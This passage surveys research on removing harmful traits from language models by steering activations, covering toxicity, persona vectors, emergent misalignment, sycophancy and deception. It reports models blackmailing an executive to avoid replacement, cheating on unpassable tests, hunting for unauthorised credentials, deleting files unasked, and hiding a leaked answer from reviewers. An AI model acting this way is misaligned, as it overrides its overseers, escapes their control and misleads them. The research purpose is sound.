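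Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes this overlap worse. They first trained tiny transformers that had to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the features' directions could not all be perpendicular. They measured each feature's entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. A rare feature was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement dropped sharply as they added training data for it.

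They then trained versions of a real language model, Olmo 1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Linear classifiers applied to the attention heads detected toxicity slightly better in the model with 4chan data, and the classifiers were especially accurate on more of its heads. To detoxify the models, Li and colleagues steered the activations of 30 such heads away from toxicity. Cross-entropy loss, in the last column below, is the logarithm of perplexity.

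| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering and lost less of its language ability. This advantage was clearest on ToxiGen. On the other benchmark, the 4chan model with medium steering only about matched the clean model with strong steering. The toxic data also helped DPO, lowering its ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5, but hardly helped ordinary fine-tuning. Above 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic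 again, though there is little reason to expect the same threshold in a model with far more parameters and data.

Adding toxic data during training thus made toxicity easier to subtract later. The clean model still wrote toxic text, but its representation of toxicity was too blurred to remove precisely. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that filtering toxic text from the training data made a model write less toxic text but also made it worse at identifying toxicity.

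### What replaces the insult

Toxicity is well suited to subtraction because the model already has something acceptable to write instead. In an example from Lee and colleagues, GPT-2's five most likely next words after "Holy" were "cow" and four swear words of varying strength. After they subtracted a toxic neuron's vector, the list began with "Cow" and "Grail", which GPT-2 had already learned could follow "Holy". This resembles the case of the ten candidate answers, but it is easier because a sentence has many harmless continuations, while a question may have only one right answer.

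The same method changed the most likely ending of "You are such a piece of" to "work". The completed sentence is still an insult, though it contains no rude word.

Most of these experiments would miss such insults. Duan and colleagues chose their directions with a list of swear words, though they note that another signal could replace it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) notes that Detoxify learned mostly from explicit abuse, and therefore adds a second classifier trained to recognise stereotypes and other implicit toxicity. On this measure, a word filter lowered the score of a small model, Pythia 1B, only from 0.548 to 0.450. DPO lowered it to 0.401, and the paper's own method, which works on the influence of individual training examples, lowered it to 0.245. Subtle toxicity can therefore be reduced, but much of it remains after rude words are filtered out.

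In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered selected attention heads on both kinds of text. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell by 28% on a set built from implicit hate speech and by 23% on a set of mostly open abuse. Subtle hate looks no harder to remove by these figures, but they come from Detoxify, an automated classifier. Two people who rated 60 outputs without knowing which version wrote them also found a 23% drop across all the datasets combined. Stronger steering lowered the Detoxify score for open abuse to 0.01, but it more than doubled perplexity and left the text barely fluent.

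Wang and colleagues also suspected that one direction is too coarse for all the forms that toxicity takes. For each input, they built a separate direction from the 256 most similar training examples. This lowered toxicity only slightly, from 0.183 to 0.173, and raised perplexity. Some harm depends on context in a way that perhaps no such direction can capture. A joke about someone's accent can be friendly between siblings and cruel in a letter rejecting a job applicant. If the model does not represent that difference, the failure comes from something the model lacks, so there is no feature for the cruelty that could be subtracted.

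Subtraction can also remove too much. The toxic texts in ToxiGen are aimed at 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. If the harmless texts they are compared with name these groups less often, the difference of averages partly encodes whether a group is mentioned at all, and a model steered away from it will avoid mentioning them. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by having another model rewrite each toxic sentence as a harmless one with the same content. They still warn that their method could silence marginalised voices.

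A model might then decline to discuss a minority's history, or soften the account of someone who has suffered abuse. The repair would turn a failure of commission into one of omission, and perplexity on Wikipedia text would hardly reflect the change. The fallback that makes toxicity easy to subtract, a mild phrase such as "Holy cow", is also the wrong output when a person filing a complaint about a slur needs to include the slur.

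## Can flattery, malice and other bad traits be subtracted?

Toxicity classifiers and lists of swear words are of little use for detecting malice and flattery, because a model can recommend fraud politely and a flattering answer may consist entirely of compliments. Researchers instead have a second language model score whole answers for a trait, and they look for the trait in activations averaged over each answer.

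### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed the method that Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes. It starts from the name of a trait and a description in plain language, and the rest is automated:

1. A language model turns the description into opposed instructions, for instance to be evil or to be good, and into questions whose answers could show the trait.
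2. A model answers the questions under each instruction, and a judge model discards answers that do not show what the instruction asked for.
3. The model under study processes both sets of answers. At each layer, the software averages the residual stream over all answer tokens and takes the usual difference of averages, v.

In Anthropic's tests, the component h·v rose before the model started its answer, so it predicted the trait in the answer that followed. Adding v while the model wrote produced the trait.

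*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) scored traits the same way as Chen and colleagues, by asking 20 questions ten times each and having GPT-4.1 mini rate every answer from 0 to 100. The same model rated coherence separately.

### Subtracting the trait or preventing it

Anthropic's post focuses on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned the models on flawed data to give them these traits. One dataset contained only wrong answers to maths problems, yet training on it increased all three traits.

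Subtracting the persona vector after this training reduced the trait, but also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers then added the vector during fine-tuning and left it out afterwards, which they call preventative steering. This limited the trait with "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine, explaining that the added vector already makes the model more malicious, so the model can fit the bad data with less change to its own weights.

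One reader disputed the claim about MMLU. They read the plot for evil as showing that preventive steering at strength 1 lowered the trait score from about 90 to 50, but also lowered MMLU from about 58 to 50, which would be a serious loss on a test where guessing earns 25. The post shows curves without a table, so the reader had to estimate these values by eye, and the caption describes a loss of that kind only for subtraction after training. Later results mostly support Anthropic. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, varied the strength from 0 to 3 in three models, and MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points in any series, but they did not test evil. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested evil and found a negligible effect on MMLU, but they trained on correct medical advice, which does not make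 a model evil even without steering.

Subtraction can also destroy knowledge that MMLU doesn't test. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then tried subtracting the vector after training and adding it during training, each at the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with subtraction and 79% with addition.

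A likely reason is that new facts and inventions are both statements that the model's earlier training gave it no grounds to make. The hallucination vector would then partly encode a tendency to state unfamiliar things, and subtracting it would suppress the true ones as well. In this experiment, subtraction fixed a failure of commission (inventing facts) but caused a failure of omission (not stating new facts that were true).

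Tang and colleagues found that prevention was far less complete. Fine-tuning on bad data brought trait scores to between 89% and 100%, and the strongest preventive steering they tried left much of that in place:

| Model | Sycophancy, with prevention | Hallucination, with prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, and the training data differed too. Tang and colleagues also tried subtraction, but only in the original models, where it brought the traits from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. The two methods were therefore tested on different tasks. In one case, hallucination in Llama, subtraction also reduced coherence to 40%.

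### Why adding malice can leave less of it

Preventive steering can also weaken a trait that a model already has, whereas the vaccine comparison only explains why a model might not acquire one. Grant and colleagues found this weakening in models that earlier fine-tuning had made evil. Chen and Arditi saw sycophancy and hallucination fall from their ordinary levels to about zero when they used preventive steering during training on correct medical data.

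Grant and colleagues looked for the explanation in the gradient of the loss L, the measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. They computed its cosine with the persona vector:

C = cos(∂L/∂h, v)

Training moves against the gradient, so it strengthens the trait when C is negative and weakens it when C is positive. On evil training data, C was negative, but it became positive once the researchers added the evil vector.

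Suppose the training answers are easiest to predict when the component along v is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training pulls it up towards 5. If researchers add 6 throughout training, the total starts at 7, so training pulls the model's own component down towards −1. When they remove the 6, the model is less evil than it was at the start. Real training has no fixed target, but the example shows how adding v to the activations can make training reduce what the weights contribute along v.

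The experiments support this account. Forcing the training signal to weaken the component along v protected the model, and forcing it to strengthen that component made the model evil. Random vectors and a sycophancy vector gave no comparable protection, which rules out the explanation that any unusual vector would work by labeling the bad data.

### Emergent misalignment

The models that became evil after training on wrong maths answers are an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples produces broad malice. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

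Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They found the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most after the bad training, then steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, latent #10, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their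 malice, at strengths that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

This suggests that the bad training could build on the imitation of villains that a model learns from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens this imitation because doing so makes the advice more probable, and the villain's other habits become stronger too. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the tests detected any misalignment.

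The toxic persona was not the only cause. Several of the other nine latents represented kinds of sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of latents, so removing one might not prevent another kind of bad answer.

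In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers suppressed such latents during the bad fine-tuning itself. This prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but it returned with further passes. Copying activations from the original model into the misaligned one suggested that the returning misalignment relied on directions outside the blocked set. So the cause of the malice was present in the model and could be removed, but continued training could replace it.

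Training on good examples can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

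A hundred or so programming exercises cannot teach a model ethics, so the decent character must have survived the bad training. The exact number is less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. GPT-4o learned from different data, so this does not refute OpenAI's result.

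### Removing a villain or restoring the assistant

Bad fine-tuning may both strengthen a bad character and weaken the good one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found both effects in four open models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security material. After this training, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Compared with copies trained on good answers from the same field, the misaligned models had more active latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and less active latents for refusal, empathy and the identity of an assistant.

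The researchers then tried both repairs. In Gemma 2, subtracting a latent linked to megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to close to 1% in all three fields. Adding back latents that the bad training had suppressed worked about as well. As with the blinded cats, the fact that one repair works does not rule out the other diagnosis.

The latent that best produced malice often differed from the one that best removed it. Subtracting the strongest malice-producing latent did not realign Qwen or Gemma 2 across the three fields, so something else probably caused their malice.

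It is also unclear whether a villain was added or the assistant removed when steering alone, with no change to the weights, causes emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, ran 6,000 programming requests through the original and fine-tuned models, and averaged the difference at each layer:

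v = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original)

They added 3v to the original model's activations while it read each test prompt and wrote the start of its answer. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of harm they tested, and overall more often than the model fine-tuned on insecure code. Vectors from bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports also worked. Stronger steering eventually reduced the harm, but only as the text became incoherent.

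If the fine-tuning raised a villain feature by 2 and lowered an assistant feature by 3, then v contains both changes, and adding it also lowers the assistant feature. The tests also consisted of requests for harmful content, so a vector that only weakened refusal would have scored well on them. Emergent misalignment in the original sense means harmful answers to innocent questions. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, one of the two benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used.

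### The assistant axis

A model can lose its usual character without any bad training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed an average activation vector for each role. The main difference among these vectors was how closely the role resembled the models' default character, the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis accordingly:

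v = (average h as the default assistant) − (average h over the other roles)

They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. In another, the user's family was worried about them, and Qwen called the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind".

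Instead of steering by a fixed amount, the researchers set a lower limit τ for the component along the axis:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

With v of length one and a limit of 4, the formula adds 2.5v when the component is 1.5 and nothing when it is 6. They chose a limit close to the assistant's average and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without the limit, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the troubling conversations with the limit, the models still offered sympathy but encouraged contact with other people.

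Although the formula only ever adds v, the repair could be either supplying a missing signal or cancelling an opposing one, because a component of 1.5 can arise in two ways. Earlier layers may have written only 1.5, in which case the signal is missing. Or they may have written the usual 6 while other parts of the model, set off by the conversation, wrote −4.5. The limit would then be a subtractive fix, since it would cancel an opposing contribution and move the activation no further than its normal value. The residual stream holds only the sum, so the limit works equally well in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to ablate whatever writes against the axis during the drift and see whether the assistant behavior returns.

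One of Lu and colleagues' findings supports the missing-signal explanation. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant therefore leaves room for whatever character the conversation suggests, and any malice comes from that character rather than from the distance itself. But the far end of the axis has some content of its own, since pushing Llama and Gemma a long way towards it produced mystical, theatrical prose.

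Even if the signal is missing, it is one the model computes on its own in ordinary conversations. The limit adds no knowledge or new skill.

### Traits outside the default character

For many traits there is little to subtract. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b before and after adding persona vectors. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were strong from the start and hardly changed. The largest gains were in traits that are not part of the default character, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

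Part of this pattern follows from the scoring, because a trait that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10. Zeng and colleagues also did not test subtraction systematically. Their results show which bad traits a user could easily switch on, but are weaker evidence about whether a developer could switch them off.

The researchers also found a direction for evil that the usual method had missed, because gpt-oss-20b refused instructions to be evil and so gave no evil answers to average. They computed the vector in a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. The evil score reached 62 out of 100 at the best layer. A model's refusal to display a trait therefore doesn't prove that it lacks a direction for that trait.

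Ablation has worked less well on ordinary personality traits. *The Steerable Self* compares ways of changing the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in small Llama models. Adding a difference-of-averages vector could raise or lower the traits, and it increased scores by about 25% at the best layer. Projecting the direction out did not reliably change the behaviour.

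The nature of these traits may explain the difference. Extraversion is a scale on which every character has a position, and an ordinary answer may lie near the middle. If outgoing answers have a component of 3 along v, reserved ones −3 and ordinary ones 0.5, then ablating v by projection moves an ordinary answer only from 0.5 to 0, which nobody would notice, because the answer has no excess of extraversion to remove. Adding a positive or negative multiple of v can move it to either end of the scale.

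### Agreement, praise and pressure

Sycophancy is a failure of commission that can hide what a model has learned. A model that correctly answers 6 when asked for 18 − 12 may still agree with a user who says 5. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) restricted their main experiments to questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance could not explain the errors. They computed separate directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user.

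In Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both in every layer. Subtracting agreement in an early layer would therefore make the model contradict users whether they are right or wrong, while subtracting in a later layer might remove only agreement with users who are wrong.

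Steering confirmed that the directions act separately. Averaged over layers, the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than about one point. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in this test, so the main experiments increased false agreement and praise instead of removing them. They reduced only agreement with true claims, which is not a bad trait.

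Vennemeyer and colleagues did not isolate a separate direction for giving in to pressure. They studied this behavior in conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief over five turns. Adding a direction for false agreement, recomputed from such conversations, made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns when they added the direction for true agreement. Neither direction affected praise. Giving in may therefore be a form of false agreement, or it may have its own direction that nobody has isolated.

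Adding doubt may work better than subtracting agreement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* steers two models towards characters marked by doubt or scrutiny, and compares this with the standard method, which uses a direction learned from pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Both methods reduced sycophancy, although the character vectors came from general role-play and not from examples of flattery. Unlike the standard method, steering towards these characters preserved accuracy when the user was right. Perhaps a model steered towards doubt checks the user's claim, while subtracting a sycophancy direction makes it agree less whether the claim is true or not.

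## Is deception a feature that can be removed?

A model deceives when it asserts something it represents as false for some end, such as gaining a user's approval, making a sale, or just complying with an instruction to lie. For example, when a model that can work out 18 − 12 agrees with a user who says the answer is 5, it contradicts something it has computed. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia because it never learned otherwise has made an honest error, even if a lying model would give the same answer.

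Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, turn this distinction into two probabilities:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(correct answer when asked plainly)

P(lying) = 1 − P(correct answer when given a reason to lie)

Suppose a model answers 5% of questions incorrectly when asked plainly (its hallucination rate) and 95% incorrectly when told to lie (its lying rate). Removing whatever causes the lies could bring the error rate down to about 5%, but no lower, because the model doesn't know the correct answers to the remaining questions.

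A model that is deceiving already contains the truth, by definition, so fixing it doesn't require adding a fact. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate on its questions but not more honest, which suggests that more knowledge doesn't help. Deception is therefore a promising target for subtraction, but there may be no single component that causes the lie.

Experiments on deception also need to check that the model still represents the truth. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have adopted the new belief, or learned the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found, for most of them, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a model has come to represent the sky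 as green, removing a cause of lying would not make it say "blue".

### Truth directions

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true statements differ from false ones. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues made an early attempt to steer a model with such directions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and paired each question with several true and false answers. For each attention head in LLaMA 7B, they trained a linear classifier to tell the true answers from the false. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

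They kept the 48 best heads and shifted each one's output x at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is a unit vector pointing from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along θ, and α is 15. The outputs for true and false answers overlapped heavily, so a shift of 15 standard deviations far exceeds the normal difference between them. The method therefore adds a strong truth signal rather than only removing a false one.

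| Model | Truthful answers, before and after | Truthful and informative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6%, 49.1% | 30.5%, 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7%, 66.6% | 32.5%, 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6%, 88.6% | 51.5%, 74.0% |

In a separate comparison on LLaMA, a random direction raised the combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the truth direction raised it to 42.3%. So the gain came from the truth direction rather than from simply disturbing the model.

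It is less clear that the models became more honest. According to one reference answer in TruthfulQA, scholars thought the Earth was round, although many people believe they thought it was flat. A model may repeat the popular belief because it is common in the training text, not because the falsehood serves a goal. A direction learned from such questions might partly encode scepticism towards popular beliefs. Li and colleagues describe their target as "avoiding common human misconceptions". *The MASK Benchmark* found that most leading models of early 2025 scored well on truthfulness tests but often lied under pressure.

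TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and stronger steering produced more of these replies. Dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score suggests that the informative share of Vicuna's answers fell from about 93% to 84%. When LLaMA had to rank given answers and could not decline, the same intervention raised its accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. But it helped more on tests that aren't about misconceptions, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google. The direction is therefore related to correctness in general, although answering correctly more often is not the same as lying less.

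### Heads that carry a lie

Huan and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to lie and asked it for the capital of Australia. At each layer, they used the residual stream to check which word the model would predict if it stopped there. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the answer began, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply.

They then blocked parts of the computation to find the route. The formatting tokens take in information about the subject of the question around layer 10, and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The position that produces the first word of the answer collects the result around layer 13. When the researchers zeroed the feed-forward outputs at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, the model often told the truth. They found no such use of these tokens when the model answered honestly.

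Next they zeroed whole attention heads, at each step choosing the one whose removal reduced lying most. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked plainly and almost always lied about when told to. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its error rate to the hallucination rate, the lowest that removing the lies could bring it. With 20 heads zeroed, the model correctly described Jeff Bezos as the founder of Amazon when told to make something up about him, whereas before it had described a line cook from New Orleans.

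Steering removed deception less completely. A direction computed from 200 pairs of prompts, applied at layers 10 to 15, raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% while the model was still instructed to lie. MMLU accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.7%.

These lies have a removable cause, but it may be little more than the instruction to lie. If the heads carry the word "lie" to the place where the model forms its answer, zeroing them has much the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt. Zeroing them would not help with a model that lies without being told to.

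*The Point of No Return* (2026) studies deception without such an instruction in four reasoning models. It copies the outputs of selected heads from honest runs into deceptive ones and measures how much deception falls. One control copies the outputs of random heads instead. Another keeps the selected heads but shuffles which honest run supplies the outputs.

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads | Selected heads, shuffled source |
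|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 53.2% | 13.6% | 34.3% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 45.5% | 2.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.4% | 27.9% | 67.1% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, so deception can have a localised cause even when no one asked the model to lie. But more than half of the effect remained after the shuffling in every model. The heads may carry a general signal that is similar across honest runs, or deception may be easy to disrupt at these heads.

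*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. It found that deceptive answers are unstable, and that disturbing the prompt, output or activations tends to make a model honest again. This would explain why even random heads reduced deception by 28% in GPT-OSS. It also makes random controls especially important here.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads by how strongly they write to the residual stream when a model lies on instruction, and compared this with the ranking for sycophancy. The rank correlation was between 0.73 and 0.93 in seven models. In Qwen3 8B, 25 of the top 34 heads were the same, when about one would be expected by chance. These heads also help the model judge whether a statement is true, so removing them might stop a lie by damaging that ability, which the model also needs to answer truthfully.

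### Latents labelled "deception"

If a sparse autoencoder has a latent labelled "deception", turning it down might stop the model from lying. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game of hidden identities. The model receives a transcript of the first rounds, in which it secretly leads one of two teams. The other players then demand to know which team it is on. A rule forbids lying, but nothing enforces it, and telling the truth would probably make the model lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some played only twice.

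In one version, the teams were snails and slugs, and Llama 3.3 70B led the slugs. The researchers searched for latents with labels related to deception and turned them down as far as the software allowed. The model still claimed to be a snail. Turning the latents up did not stop the lies either. The researchers tried more than 100 such latents across their experiments. By contrast, turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

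The labels are one likely problem, since they describe the texts on which a latent is active. A latent that is active on a novel about betrayal may represent the topic of deception, and a model can deceive someone without writing about deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that Gemma's latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of its lies, so there was usually no activation to subtract.

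The failure is therefore better evidence about the labels than about whether deception has a removable cause. The signal could also be spread over many latents that nobody would label "deception". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that latents from Gemma 2 27B, used together, detected deception about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse, so the autoencoder had kept the information without isolating it. The game also complicates the result, because bluffing is part of playing it and a model might represent "I am a Snail" more as a good move than as deceit.

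Even a well-labelled latent can have an unexpected effect. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a session in which an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Turning the latent down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also suppressed the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the misconduct more frequent, and a larger increase led to refusal.

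Anthropic suggests that such latents encode both the forbidden action and its bad connotations. Removing one could therefore remove the model's signal that the action is wrong along with its inclination to take it. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 also represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out, so the model had such a signal in those cases.

### Desperation and calm

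A lie serves an end, so changing what pushes the model towards that end might work better than looking for the lie itself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studied one such pressure. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and derived a vector for each emotion. The vectors represent emotion concepts, and the work does not show that the model feels anything.

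One test of the vectors used a scenario in which the model runs a fictional company's email. The model reads emails showing that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model considered how little time it had left. Adding this vector increased blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

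The same vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. This is closer to deception than blackmail is, because a blackmailer's threat can be sincere. With "desperate" turned up, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm, so a reader would have seen no sign of the pressure.

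Other emotions had less simple effects. Turning down "nervous" increased blackmail, so in that case subtraction seems to have removed a restraint. A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 12B, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, compared an emotion direction with a direction for the decision to blackmail. A classifier could tell, although not very reliably, whether the model was about to blackmail the executive from the activations at the end of its reasoning. Subtracting the decision direction lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a change within the noise. The author then tried projection, and steering along a direction from calm to desperate.

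| Change to Gemma 3 12B | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Decision direction projected out at all layers | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| Towards desperation | 80% | 80% |
| Towards calm, twice as strong | 0% | 73% |
| Random directions, twice as strong | 0% | 0% |

Projecting out the decision direction seemed to fix the model only because it turned all the output into gibberish. Steering towards calm worked without breaking the model, but each figure comes from only 15 to 20 runs, and there was no random control at the lower strength. The decision and emotion directions were also similar, with a cosine of about 0.75, and were applied at different layers and scales. The emotion direction may therefore have worked because of where and how strongly it was applied, not because emotion was the cause.

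Calm can also make misconduct more likely. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Adding "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take more of these actions. Adding vectors for frustration, paranoia, or character traits such as caution had the opposite effect. Calm may reduce misconduct that comes from pressure but increase misconduct that comes from haste, in which case no emotion would be safe to remove in general.

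### Is deception just a plan?

There may be no deception feature to remove, because deceiving someone takes abilities that a model also uses for honest work. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a deceiver has to treat another person's false belief as a step in its plan. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements: representing one's own situation, pursuing goals, and representing what others believe. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly derives deception from abilities to perceive, plan and act. A model that couldn't represent false beliefs might deceive less, but it would also be a poor tutor, since a tutor has to work out what a student has misunderstood.

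One incident with Mythos Preview shows how much ordinary reasoning a deception can involve. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search accidentally returned the answer to its task. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval around it so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". This required it to represent the true value, estimate what a reviewer would find suspicious, and choose a plausible error. Each of these steps would also be useful to an honest statistician, even though latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up.

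The results for instructed lies count against the strong form of this view. Zeroing 12 heads stopped the lies, and steering against them lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. But giving a false one-word answer hardly requires planning. MMLU also tests factual knowledge, so it would not show whether a model had become worse at representing other people's beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes deception that is a conditioned response to a cue from deception that depends on inferences about someone's state of mind. The lying heads look more like part of a conditioned response. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that most studies of strategic deception explicitly prompt it or strongly guide the model towards it, so they too may provide little evidence about deception that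 a model plans for itself.

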